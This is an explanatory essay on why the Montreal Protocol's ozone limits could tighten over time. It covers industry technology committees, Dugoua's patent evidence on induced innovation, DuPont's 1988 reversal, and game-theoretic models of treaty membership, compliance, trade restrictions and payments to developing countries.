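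The best examples come from solvents and halons, where observers had expected the least progress:

- The solvents committee learned that AT&T and a small firm had developed a circuit-board cleaner from terpenes, a type of chemical that the electronics industry and the big CFC producers had both ignored.
- Experts on a site visit saw a German machine that soldered in a controlled atmosphere, which reduced the need to clean the parts afterwards. User firms agreed to buy the machine and exchanged reports on how to improve it.
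- The halons committee, made up largely of military and civilian firefighting experts, found that better-designed tests and better management of existing stocks would greatly reduce the need for new halons.

If this account is right, the committees could help create agreement as well as carry it out. A government that resists a deadline because its industry sees no substitute has less reason to resist once a committee has found one. De Burca even says that the committees effectively set the schedule for restrictions. This is compatible with the rule against recommending policy because, once governments have agreed to end each use as soon as they can, a technical finding that a substitute works nearly settles the date.

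Sabel and Victor also think that companies needed a threat before they would cooperate. They call this threat a penalty default, meaning an outcome that every party likes less than what they could work out together. A company that knows its product may soon be illegal has a reason to share what it knows about substitutes to influence the rules. De Burca identifies American trade restrictions as the early threat in the Protocol's case, and these came from outside the treaty's review procedure.

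In *We need political not technological innovation*, a reply to Sabel and Victor, the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni rejects the emphasis on institutions. Battistoni argues that the "real story" is that the major CFC producers could make more money from the newer chemicals. Those producers were also few and made a fairly small range of products.

This objection is strong where one manufactured chemical replaced another, as in refrigeration, but it explains less about solvents and halons. Large chemical companies had nothing obvious to gain from a terpene cleaner, a machine that made cleaning unnecessary, or fire services that released less halon in tests. Even there, AT&T and the German manufacturer had made their inventions without the committee. The committee found the inventions and told other firms about them, which may have saved years.

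## Why deeper cuts became affordable after 1987

In 1979 the Rand Corporation estimated that the United States could cut its use of CFCs by at most 25% at any price, while a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put the limit at 50%, according to the ozone historian Edward Parson in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*. Ten years later, the Protocol's new technology panel reported that use of the five CFCs in the treaty could fall by more than 95% by 2000. In 1991 its successor estimated that nearly all use could end between 1995 and 1997. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes both later estimates.

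The change was probably partly in what companies were willing to admit. The 1979 studies relied on surveys and interviews with companies, which had no incentive to tell regulators that a ban would be easy. But companies also did a great deal of new research after 1987. If the treaty caused that research, the modest first agreement helped bring about the stronger ones.

### How one cut can make the next one cheaper

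Economists use the term induced innovation for research and invention that happen because a rule makes the old technology more expensive to use. For the ozone treaty, the argument is that a binding cut leads companies to expect CFCs to become scarce and expensive. Companies then develop substitutes that were not worth the money while CFCs were cheap. As the substitutes improve, a further cut costs less, so at the next review governments accept a limit they had refused before.

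In 1987 the first reductions looked cheap. Users could recycle CFCs, waste less of them or, for a few purposes such as fast-food foam packaging, switch to chemicals already on sale. Costs rose steeply for further cuts, and nobody knew by how much. Industry thought it could manage roughly a 50% cut over a decade.

The economist Eugenie Dugoua suggests modelling induced innovation by letting the cost of further cuts fall with the cuts already made. A simple version has two equations:

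cost of the last unit cut in round t = cₜ × aₜ

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ × (1 − λ × aₜ)

Here a is the share of CFCs that countries have eliminated, c measures how expensive cutting is, and λ is how much companies learn from each cut. Suppose c starts at 100 and governments will accept a cost of up to 50. In the first round, they agree to eliminate 50% of CFCs. If λ is 0.8, c then falls to 60, and in the second round they can afford to eliminate 83%. After that, c falls to 20, and they can afford a complete phase-out.

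These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the result depends on λ. If λ is zero, governments stay at 50% however often they meet. The same happens if companies ignore the first cut, because nobody learns anything unless companies actually make reductions.

### What happened to patents and research

For a long time the evidence for this argument was mostly testimony. Benedick told the Senate that the treaty had unleashed "a veritable technological revolution", and he wrote in his memoir that it was moving industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023), the first quantitative study of the question, criticizes him for supporting these claims only with articles from the *New York Times* and a chemical trade magazine. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the study as Dugoua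 (2025).

Dugoua tracked 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from an industry-sponsored study from December 1988 and two from histories of the treaty. She searched 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every known name of each molecule, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules. Companies held more than 96% of the patents.

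A rise after 1987 would not prove much alone, because chemical research might have been growing anyway. Dugoua therefore needed molecules with similar industrial uses that had nothing to do with ozone. She took them from the list of hazardous air pollutants in US law, which includes benzene and formaldehyde, and left out three that companies had proposed as CFC substitutes. Her main method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

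effect = (substitutes after 1987 − substitutes before) − (pollutants after 1987 − pollutants before)

Anything that raised patenting equally in both groups cancels out. The method assumes that patenting in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the treaty. To make this more plausible, Dugoua used the 28 pollutants whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes. She also used software to identify the documents' topics so she could adjust for differences in industrial use.

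By this method, inventors applied for about 21 extra patents per substitute per year from 1988 to 1992, a rise of almost 400% over the pre-1987 average of 5.4. The difference becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, and for patents it keeps growing. The estimate of 21 leaves out years when nobody mentioned a molecule, since there is no topic data for them. Including those years lowers the estimate to about 17.

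There is also some double counting. About 40% of the patents mention more than one molecule, so a single invention can enter the calculation several times. Dugoua's second method counts each patent once by treating all 14 substitutes as a single case. Since no single pollutant is a good match for that combined case, she built an artificial one, called a synthetic control. It is a weighted average of pollutants from a pool of 30, with weights chosen so that the average follows the substitutes' patent counts and topics closely up to 1985. The later path of the average then serves as an estimate of what would have happened to the substitutes without the treaty:

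effect in year t = Yₜ − Σ wⱼ × Yⱼₜ

Y is the number of patents that mention any substitute, Yⱼ is the number that mention pollutant j, and w is that pollutant's weight. To see whether chance could produce a similar gap, Dugoua repeated the calculation for each pollutant as if the treaty had covered it. The gap for the real substitutes was larger than most of the gaps for these pollutants.

| Method | Extra patents a year | Rise in patents | Extra articles a year | Rise in articles |
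|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, with no comparison group | 30 per molecule | 551% | 13 per molecule | 594% |
| Difference-in-differences | 21 per molecule | almost 400% | 13 per molecule | 576% |
| Synthetic control | 84 in total | about 135% | 49 in total | about 177% |

The synthetic control is probably the better measure of new work, because it counts each invention once. By that measure, patenting still more than doubled. But a research centre's policy summary of *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* overstates the effect by crediting the treaty and what followed it with almost all the innovation on CFC substitutes. If patenting would otherwise have stayed at its earlier level, a rise of 135% means about 43 of every 100 later patents would have appeared anyway. Even with a rise of 400%, 20 of every 100 would have.

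The list of molecules may also bias the result. Industry drew up most of it 15 months after the signing, when companies already knew which candidates they were pursuing, so the count would miss research before 1987 on candidates that failed. Dugoua would answer that surprises were unlikely, since a good substitute needed a structure close to that of a CFC and chemists knew which molecules qualified.

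### Whether later cuts really cost less

The study supports the second step of the argument much better than the third, because patents measure effort and Dugoua did not measure how far the cost of replacing CFCs fell. The study also covers only 14 molecules, so it omits methods that used none of them, including the terpene cleaner and the new soldering machines that the solvents committee found.

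Other evidence suggests that costs did fall. In 1988, according to Falkner, people in the industry did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading refrigerant substitute, before 1993. A year later DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, announced that it would begin production by the end of 1990. World consumption of CFC-113, a solvent that electronics manufacturers had insisted they needed for cleaning circuit boards, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States*, which draws on ten case studies, found that many American industries gave up CFCs faster, more cheaply or with greater environmental benefit than expected.

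Parson adds that companies kept cutting ahead of the legal limits, so the limits could look almost superfluous. These early cuts fit the argument if companies were preparing for stricter rules, but they would also have happened if substitutes had become attractive for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

### Whether companies already had substitutes

Many writers think the treaty succeeded because substitutes were ready. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues this using the example of DuPont, which identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, seven years before the treaty was signed.

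Chemists had patented uses of some of these compounds in the 1930s, but nobody had yet established whether most of them were safe to breathe over many years, how to make them cheaply in bulk, or which lubricants and equipment would work with them. Patents that mention HFC-134a rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990, which suggests that the work had not been finished in 1980. Two of the 14 substitutes were already in production, but one was too toxic for most uses other than foams, and the other would have required refrigerator makers to change their equipment.

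Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, agree on this point, although they think DuPont supported the treaty mainly for profit. DuPont had spent about $70 million looking for replacements. Its scientists had found several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. DuPont and other producers gave up around 1981, when the threat of regulation faded. They did so because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were legal.

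Candidate substitutes existed, and companies knew roughly what they would cost, but there was no market for them, and only governments could create one. The political scientist Karen Litfin describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because many people also thought that governments would not regulate without the promise of substitutes.

Patent applications don't support the stronger claim that companies had already developed substitutes and kept them secret. European producers suspected DuPont of this when it came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Dugoua reasons that a company with a secret substitute would have rushed to patent it before a competitor did, once the treaty was signed in September 1987. Her monthly counts show no burst of applications after the signing, only a gradual rise over the next two years. Of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after 1987, 87%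 had not done so before, and these newcomers accounted for 43% of the patents.

DuPont and Allied, another American producer, are a partial exception. Both applied within weeks of the signing for patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some techniques, but most of their patents came after 1989. The test rules out a hidden breakthrough fairly well, but it can't detect know-how that a company never tried to patent, and DuPont must have learned something from the $70 million it spent.

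### Whether consumers drove the research

Companies might also have looked for substitutes because customers were turning against CFCs. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025) credit the ozone layer's recovery to consumer boycotts, along with scientists, public policy and new technology.

To test this, Dugoua went through 1,001 requests companies had made to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for permission to use particular substitutes. Six of the 14 molecules had only uses that consumers never see, such as cooling large buildings and cleaning precision parts. Patents rose sharply after 1987 for almost all of these six too. The rise was larger for molecules in consumer products, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the topics of the patents.

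Public concern in the United States wasn't especially strong either. In a poll taken around the end of 1987, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, according to Dialogue Earth.

Boycotts mattered for spray cans. American companies began dropping CFC sprays in 1975, before the law required it, and Falkner describes European manufacturers doing the same in the late 1980s once a few rivals advertised "ozone friendly" cans. But replacing CFCs in spray cans needed hardly any new research, since manufacturers could use hydrocarbons or a pump. The two accounts are compatible if consumers sped up the easy cuts and the expectation of regulation drove research on the hard ones. By the end of the 1980s, most European countries were on course to cut CFCs in sprays by 90%, which helped the negotiators by making a stricter treaty look feasible before the London meeting.

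### What the study cannot separate

Dugoua compares the years after 1987 with the years before, so her estimate includes the effects of anything after 1987 that affected CFC substitutes but not the comparison pollutants. She acknowledges that this includes the 1990 and 1992 changes to the treaty, ratification by each country, and domestic laws such as the US Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. Patents respond with a delay, and the 1987 text was the only version of the treaty for less than half the period covered by the patent estimate, which runs to 1992.

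The later treaty changes are not a serious problem for the start-weak strategy, because if the first agreement led to the second, the research that followed the second is partly a result of the first. The new evidence about ozone is a bigger problem, because governments and companies would have received it with or without a treaty. The Ozone Trends Panel reported in March 1988, six months after the signing, that ozone was thinning. Yearly patent counts cannot separate the effects of two events so close together.

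The consumer test rules out only one way the evidence could have had an effect. Companies read the same report as their customers, and an executive who had never heard of the Montreal Protocol could have concluded from the report that governments would soon restrict CFCs. Dugoua compares the actual outcome with one in which individual countries took limited action. Even without the treaty, some of the same research would have taken place after the 1988 findings.

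The number of patents stayed flat until 1987 even though the ozone hole had been public knowledge since 1985, which favours the treaty as the explanation. But scientists still disagreed in those years about whether CFCs caused the hole, so the comparison with 1988 is imperfect.

### The evidence of 1988 and DuPont's reversal

The panel's report confirmed the theory, implicated CFCs and halons in the Antarctic hole, and found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. The models behind the 1987 limits had predicted neither the hole nor the northern losses, so, as Benedick points out, they were probably underestimating future losses as well. In September 1988 the head of the EPA cited the panel's work when he said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Montreal limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

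DuPont's behaviour shows how much difference the panel's report made. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper on the company, quotes a letter that its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators on 4 March 1988. About six months after the treaty was signed, he still held that the scientific evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. The panel released its findings on 15 March, and nine days later, on 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production entirely.

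This timing makes it hard to attribute the reversal to the treaty alone, but the report can't fully explain it either. DuPont had restarted its research on substitutes in 1986 and had already begun to see them as its future, so by 1988 it had less to lose. Maxwell and Briscoe think the report only accelerated a decision the company had largely made. Falkner also notes that the findings did not require any particular policy. Most of the industries that used CFCs continued to defend the 1987 limits as a reasonable compromise after reading the same report.

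DuPont's announcement mattered to governments because they relied on companies to find substitutes for CFCs. According to Falkner, governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes. When DuPont, the largest producer, said it could stop making CFCs, opponents could no longer argue convincingly that a phase-out was impossible.

### What producers stood to gain

DuPont also had commercial reasons to replace CFCs. Its main CFCs had earned little since the 1970s, when the American ban on most CFC sprays left producers with more factories than they needed. Substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times the price. They were much harder to make, which would keep out smaller competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford the risk of switching.

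These motives existed before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused them. DuPont announced its support for international limits in September 1986, a year before the signing, partly because its staff expected strict American rules if industry did nothing. This lends some support to Battistoni's view that profit was the real explanation. But DuPont at first wanted only to stop production from growing, and it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. Its commercial interest is a much better explanation for why it was willing to accept regulation than for how fast the regulation came.

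A similar change took place in Germany. Falkner recounts that Hoechst, the country's largest CFC producer, endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut. In April 1989 it set a deadline of 1995. CFCs made up about 0.5% of its turnover, and it was already moving into more profitable chemicals. The German government then pressed the rest of the European Community for an early phase-out, against resistance from Britain, France and Spain. This largely explains the Community's reversal between 1987 and 1990. In the United States, where DuPont still doubted that it could complete its phase-out by 1997, the government argued for a deadline of 2000.

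Induced innovation made it easier to tighten the limits on CFCs but harder to limit their substitutes. Producers who had invested in HCFCs wanted time to earn back their investment, and they warned that early limits would discourage users from giving up CFCs. In London, governments set only a voluntary end date for HCFCs, 2040 at the latest. In Copenhagen, they made the phase-out binding but let it run until 2030, after lobbying by American chemical companies and makers of cooling equipment. All 14 molecules in Dugoua's study were HCFCs or HFCs, and governments eventually had to restrict both groups.

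### What the mechanism needs

The first requirement is an obligation that companies find difficult to meet. Before 1987 a few governments and companies had acted alone, but mostly on spray cans, where switching cost almost nothing, and these steps produced little research. American companies had already given up CFC sprays, so to make the 1987 cut and halve their remaining use, they had to change refrigeration, foams and solvents. Parson thinks it was crucial that the technology panel began work just after governments adopted this cut, since companies sent their best experts largely because they needed help to comply. The obligation also has to cover competitors, because a company that pays for an expensive substitute loses business if its rivals can keep selling CFCs. The treaty's trade restrictions reduced that risk.

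Companies must also expect the rules to last and probably to tighten. DuPont's research spending closely followed the threat of regulation. The company spent heavily in the 1970s, stopped around 1981, started again in 1986, and spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. An environmental manager at an electronics company told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall", so the company preferred to move at its own pace instead of waiting for DuPont. Parson reports that where companies believed they could block further controls, the panel failed to attract serious participation and its reports were weak. A treaty can create such expectations, but so can the prospect of domestic American law, which was enough to restart DuPont's research in 1986.

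Finally, it has to be feasible to develop a substitute. With CFCs, chemists knew roughly where to look, and the chemical was such a small part of the price of a refrigerator that buyers would hardly notice if it cost several times as much. Even so, progress differed between industries. Electronics companies could redesign their own cleaning processes, and by the early 1990s most had committed to giving up CFCs by 1995. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners waited for the chemical companies to supply a new refrigerant. Under the same treaty, use of ozone-depleting chemicals for cooling rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. American carmakers did not plan to introduce air conditioning that ran on HFC-134a until 1994, the year DuPont meant to stop making CFCs. About 140 million cars already on the road still needed CFCs, and the US government asked DuPont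 to keep producing them for another year.

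## How much a treaty without an enforcer can ask of its members

By the early 1990s many countries could afford to give up CFCs, but a government may still prefer to leave the cuts to others. A country that does nothing gets the same protection from the ozone layer as one that has closed its CFC plants. Economists call this free riding. Because the treaty has to be self-enforcing, countries will stay only if membership is worth what it costs them, and each round of tightening raises that cost. Game theorists have tried to work out how high the cost can go before countries leave.

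### Why only three countries join

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, sets out the standard model in a simple form. All countries are identical. Each one chooses a contribution x, such as the tonnes of emissions it cuts beyond what it would cut for its own benefit. The contribution costs the country bx²/2, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost. Each unit also brings every other country a benefit of c. A country's payoff is therefore

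c × (total contributions of all other countries) − bx²/2

Countries first decide whether to join. The m members then choose the contributions that are best for the members as a group, while outsiders contribute nothing. One more unit from a member is worth c to each of the other m − 1 members and costs the contributor bx, so the group's best choice is

x = (m − 1)c/b

The more members there are, the more each one contributes, because each contribution benefits more partners. This makes a large treaty very productive but also expensive to belong to. A member that leaves saves the whole cost of its contribution. The others respond only by reducing theirs by c/b each, since they no longer take the leaver's benefit into account. The two payoffs are

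staying: (m − 1)²c²/2b

leaving: (m − 1)(m − 2)c²/b

In a treaty with m members, a country does at least as well by staying as by leaving only if m − 1 ≥ 2(m − 2), which means m ≤ 3. In units of c²/b, a member of a ten-country treaty gets 40.5 by staying and 72 by leaving. In a four-country treaty it gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving, and in a three-country treaty the two payoffs are equal.

The limit does not depend on b or c. Cheaper cuts or worse damage make a treaty more valuable, but they raise the reward for leaving by the same proportion, so in this model they do not increase membership.

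Three members contribute 2c/b each, or 6c/b in total. If 21 countries cooperated fully, each would contribute 20c/b, for a total of 420c/b, so the three-member treaty achieves about 1.4% of what full cooperation would. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) reaches the same conclusion using two different models. When many countries share a resource, such agreements can do little better than no cooperation. His *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997) adds that the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small, in which case they hardly need a treaty.

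Many real treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, have far more than three members. The limit of three depends partly on the particular cost and benefit curves, and other curves allow larger groups. It also depends on countries being short-sighted. Suppose one member of a five-member treaty considers leaving. That would leave four members, still above the limit, so another would leave and the treaty would end up with three. A country gets 8 as a member of the five but only 6 as an outsider to a treaty of three, so it stays if it thinks ahead. Harstad shows by similar reasoning that some much larger treaties can be stable.

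### When asking for less achieves more

In the basic model, members ask so much of one another that countries stay out. *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) finds that agreeing on modest targets instead can bring in more countries and make the treaty more successful.

One way to represent modesty is to suppose that members give each other's interests a weight w, where w = 1 means they count a partner's benefit as fully as their own. Each member then contributes

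x = w(m − 1)c/b

Comparing the payoffs from staying and leaving, as before, gives a new limit on membership:

m ≤ 1 + 2/w

A smaller w reduces each member's contribution for any given number of partners, but it also allows more partners. At the largest stable size, these effects cancel and each member contributes 2c/b regardless of w, so total contributions rise with the number of members.

| Weight w | Largest membership | Contribution of each member | Total | Payoff of each member |
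|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2c/b | 6c/b | 2c²/b |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2c/b | 10c/b | 6c²/b |
| 0.2 | 11 | 2c/b | 22c/b | 18c²/b |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2c/b | 42c/b | 38c²/b |

The 21 countries in the last row achieve seven times as much as the three in the first, and each of them is much better off. But they still achieve only a tenth of what 21 fully cooperating countries would.

Lowering a treaty's demands stops helping once there are no more countries to attract. If the world has only 21 countries, lowering w from 0.1 to 0.05 brings in no new members and cuts the total from 42c/b to 21c/b. It can also mean that countries willing to join a demanding treaty contribute less than they would have. Harstad concludes that a broad, shallow agreement is better than a narrow, deep one when there are many countries to win over and few that are already committed. Harstad treats w as a result of the bargaining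 procedure and thinks it is low when countries choose their own contributions, as they do under the Paris Agreement.

Governments may also sign treaties to bind their successors. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models governments that want future governments to protect the environment but would like to postpone the cost themselves. Deep treaties can then have more than three members, but mostly for problems where a country suffers far more from its own pollution than from anyone else's. For gases that do equal harm wherever they come from, such as CFCs, the maximum in the model is still three members, however short-sighted governments are. The paper also finds that every country always prefers some shallow but broad agreement to a deep but narrow one.

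### What tightening does to membership

All this favours a weak start. It is less encouraging about what happens next, as a calculation from the same formulas shows.

Suppose 21 countries have joined a treaty with w = 0.1, and each contributes 2c/b. At the first review they raise w to 0.2. If everyone stayed, each would contribute 4c/b and the total would double to 84c/b. But a member would then get 72c²/b by staying and 76c²/b by leaving. Under the new rules, the treaty can keep only 11 members. Each of them contributes 2c/b, as before, so the total falls by nearly half, from 42c/b to 22c/b.

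Now suppose w stays at 0.1 but better technology halves b. Each member's contribution again doubles to 4c/b, using the old value of b, and the total reaches 84c/b. The limit stays at 21 members because it doesn't depend on b. The result is the same if c doubles, for instance because the damage turns out to be twice as bad as scientists thought. An obligation of 4c/b therefore breaks up the treaty in the earlier case but keeps all its members in this one.

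Real countries aren't identical, so this example is simplified. The treaty of 21 could also survive the tightening if its members look ahead. A member that expects its departure to lead one more to leave would get 68.4 outside a treaty of 19, less than the 72 it gets by staying. But a government would have to be confident about how the others would react.

The calculation suggests that a review date isn't enough to make tightening work. The costs or the incentives must also change. In the ozone case both changed within a few years, as substitutes became cheaper and the 1988 findings came out.

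The one exception is when the first agreement was weaker than it needed to be. Members can then tighten it without any country leaving. With 21 countries and w = 0.05, every country joins and contributes c/b. Raising w to 0.1 doubles the contributions, and every country stays. Members can use up this slack only once, though, and they can't easily tell how much they have.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) makes a similar argument about a real treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Its designers meant it as a first step, in which industrialized countries would cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average in 2008–12. Later agreements would then lower the limits repeatedly. Barrett argues that the limits were too generous, but that tightening them without changing the rest of the treaty would probably make no difference, because countries had so little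 reason to join or comply. The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada did, but by 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target, and it withdrew in 2011.

### Obeying the treaty year after year

The calculations so far assume that members keep their promises. Harstad lets the game repeat indefinitely to see when they would. A member that cheats saves the cost of its own contribution for one period, while the others contribute as agreed. Once the others discover the cheating, nobody contributes again.

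Let δ be the weight a country gives to the next period compared with the present one, so that δ = 0.9 means it values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit now. Cheating saves bx²/2 in every period but costs the country its partners' contributions, worth c(m − 1)x, from the next period on. Obeying is worthwhile if bx²/2 is no more than δc(m − 1)x, which gives

x ≤ 2δc(m − 1)/b

Modest treaties are therefore easier to obey. Substituting x = w(m − 1)c/b reduces the condition to w ≤ 2δ. With w = 1, members must value the next period at least 50% as much as the present one, but with w = 0.1, 5% is enough.

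The limit on x also rises with the number of members, because a cheat has more to lose when a large treaty collapses. In the participation model, by contrast, large treaties were harder to hold together. But this result relies on a drastic threat to abandon the whole treaty if one member cheats. If one of the 21 members in the earlier example cheated, the other 20 could carry on without it and get about 34 units each per period. They would have to give up all of that to punish one country.

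Barrett thinks members wouldn't carry out the threatened punishment. A threat is credible only if the countries that must carry it out would not all prefer to renegotiate, and the more members there are, the more they lose by punishing. Barrett also argues that countries have more trouble preventing free riding than enforcing compliance. A member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving, so a threat that keeps countries in the treaty will also deter them from cheating. Harstad tends to think compliance is the harder problem, because a country that declines to join sees the others scale back at once, whereas a cheat benefits from their full contributions until they notice. The two views differ less if members can detect cheating and respond quickly.

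How deep the cuts can be also depends on how often members detect violations. If δ is 0.9 and members detect every violation, they can sustain contributions of up to 1.8c(m − 1)/b. If they detect only one in ten, the limit falls to about 0.95c(m − 1)/b. The gaps in monitoring that let CFC-11 emissions go unexplained for years could therefore help violators and also make governments less willing to accept deep cuts.

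Punishments work best when they hurt only the offender. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization found illegal. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Kyoto had no comparable punishment; under its main penalty, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But Barrett points out that the country also had to agree to its own next limit, so it could escape the penalty by demanding a generous one.

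### Different obligations for different countries

In Harstad's model, wide membership and deep cuts appear to be alternatives. Michael Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that a treaty can have both for a large class of problems, and that the apparent trade-off comes from assuming every member must adopt the same policy.

The usual argument is that adding reluctant states dilutes an agreement. In one example, eleven states are ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, and those that join vote on one level for all members. If all eleven join, the middle state, number six, gets its preferred level. If only the five most willing join, the middle state is number three, and the cuts are deeper. Oddly, the two most willing states could pollute more than before and still comply.

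The dilution disappears if members can take on different obligations. Suppose ten eager countries would each cut 2 units and ten reluctant ones would each cut 1. A treaty among only the eager countries cuts 20 units, and so does one in which all twenty countries cut 1 unit each. If the eager countries cut 2 each and the reluctant ones cut 1, the total is 30, and the eager countries don't have to cut less for the reluctant ones to join.

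The Montreal Protocol is one of Gilligan's examples. Each country cut from its own past level, so the permitted amounts differed from the start, and developing countries had ten more years. When the treaty took effect in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world CFC consumption. Gilligan also finds no sign that the founders of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, kept out protectionist states for fear of weakening it. They invited states widely in 1947 and admitted India, one of the most protectionist, in 1948.

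This is a good objection to limiting a treaty to a small club of enthusiasts, but a weaker answer to free riding. In Gilligan's bargaining model, a proposal fails if any invited state rejects it, so a state that refuses can't count on the others going ahead without it. In Harstad's model the others do go ahead, which is why a state can gain by leaving. Differentiated obligations also don't remove the problem of tightening, since a country may still leave when its own obligation grows. But they let negotiators ask more of the countries that can bear it without driving away the rest. Harstad agrees that such an arrangement can be better than either a uniformly weak or a uniformly strong treaty.

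### Trade restrictions and the tipping point

The ozone negotiators also changed countries' incentives by restricting trade with non-members in Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members stopped importing the main CFCs and halons from non-members in January 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. By 1993 members also had to refuse imports from non-members of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. Non-members that already met the treaty's limits could obtain an exemption.

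From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when they calculated their consumption. This added to the pressure to join, because it gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to do so.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, analyse how such restrictions can turn a free-rider problem into a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do.

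In an example with 20 countries, joining costs each country 6 more than its own cuts are worth to it, and those cuts are worth 1 to each of the other 19. If all 20 join, each gains 19 − 6 = 13. Without trade restrictions, though, nobody joins, because staying out always saves 6.

Now let members stop trading with outsiders, and suppose each lost trading partner costs a country 1. If k others have joined, a country that stays out loses k. If it joins, it pays the 6 and loses its trade with the remaining 19 − k outsiders. The benefit from other countries' cuts is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Joining is better when

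k > (19 − k) + 6

which means k must be at least 13. With 12 members, an outsider prefers to stay out. With 13, every outsider wants to join, and each one that does strengthens the case for the others. There are two stable outcomes, in which either nobody joins or everybody does.

This gives the start-weak strategy some support that the earlier model did not. If the treaty asked for cuts costing 12, the tipping point would be 16. If they cost 18, no country would join until all 19 others had. But once every country has joined, one that left alone would lose 19 in trade. The members could therefore start with cuts costing 6 and later raise the cost to 18, and no single country would gain by leaving. Cuts costing 20 would be too much, because they would exceed the value of the lost trade. A group of countries that left together would also lose less, because they could keep trading with one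 another.

Barrett reports that members of the Protocol never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough. Since the bans were legally in force from 1990, this probably means that few countries stayed outside long enough to suffer much from them. Barrett thinks countries believed the threat because members would have benefited from carrying it out. Without a ban, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to members. Keeping those products out would have protected members' own industries as well as the ozone layer. In Harstad's model, by contrast, members punish a cheat by giving up the benefits of their own treaty.

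Barrett and Dannenberg warn that trade threats may fail if outsiders can retaliate, because linking trade to cooperation then creates at best a coordination game, in which countries may get stuck below the tipping point. They tested this in a laboratory by letting groups vote on whether to link trade to a public good. Groups tried the link more often when a single vote could impose it, but they coordinated better and earned more overall when it required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point.

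The ozone negotiators used the safer design. The Protocol would enter into force only once participation reached a minimum level, so early members did not have to start restricting trade on their own. In slides for a talk on climate negotiations, Barrett draws the general lesson that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

### Paying developing countries to join

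A trade ban is a weaker threat to a country that has a large home market and can make its own CFCs. This may be why India and China were still outside the Protocol when governments met in London in 1990. At that meeting, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying.

According to the OECD, richer members set the first budget at $160 million for 1991–93, with another $80 million for the accession of India and China. They agreed on $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. By July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion. A committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries approves the projects. If it can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of each group. In 1997 the World Bank, one of four agencies that run the projects, expected to eliminate more than 50,000 tonnes of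 ozone-depleting substances for $250 million, or about $5,000 a tonne.

Payments make sense because other countries benefit so much when one joins. In the numerical example, joining costs a new member 6 and brings the others 19 in total, so they could cover its whole cost and still be 13 better off. In Harstad's terms, the Fund lowers the cost b for the countries that receive the money, and a lower b allows deeper cuts without driving members away.

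Paying countries to take part doesn't abolish free riding, because each donor would like the other donors to pay. The ozone treaty's Fund divides the bill by the scale the UN uses for its own budget, so donors don't have to negotiate their shares each time. Economists disagree about payments in general. Harstad cites a 1997 paper by Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider in which payments lead to higher emissions, and a later one by Barrett in which a large coalition of very unequal countries can't form without payments. The ozone treaty looks more like Barrett's case, since the countries where CFC use was about to grow were much poorer than those that had caused most of the damage.

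The other concession to developing countries, a ten-year grace period, was less successful in some ways. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the Protocol, identifies the grace period as a source of instability. It also argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position and could have obtained more money. The OECD describes another drawback, which is that poorer countries could keep buying old technology while rich ones moved to new technology. In 1997 African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators were prolonging their dependence on CFCs.

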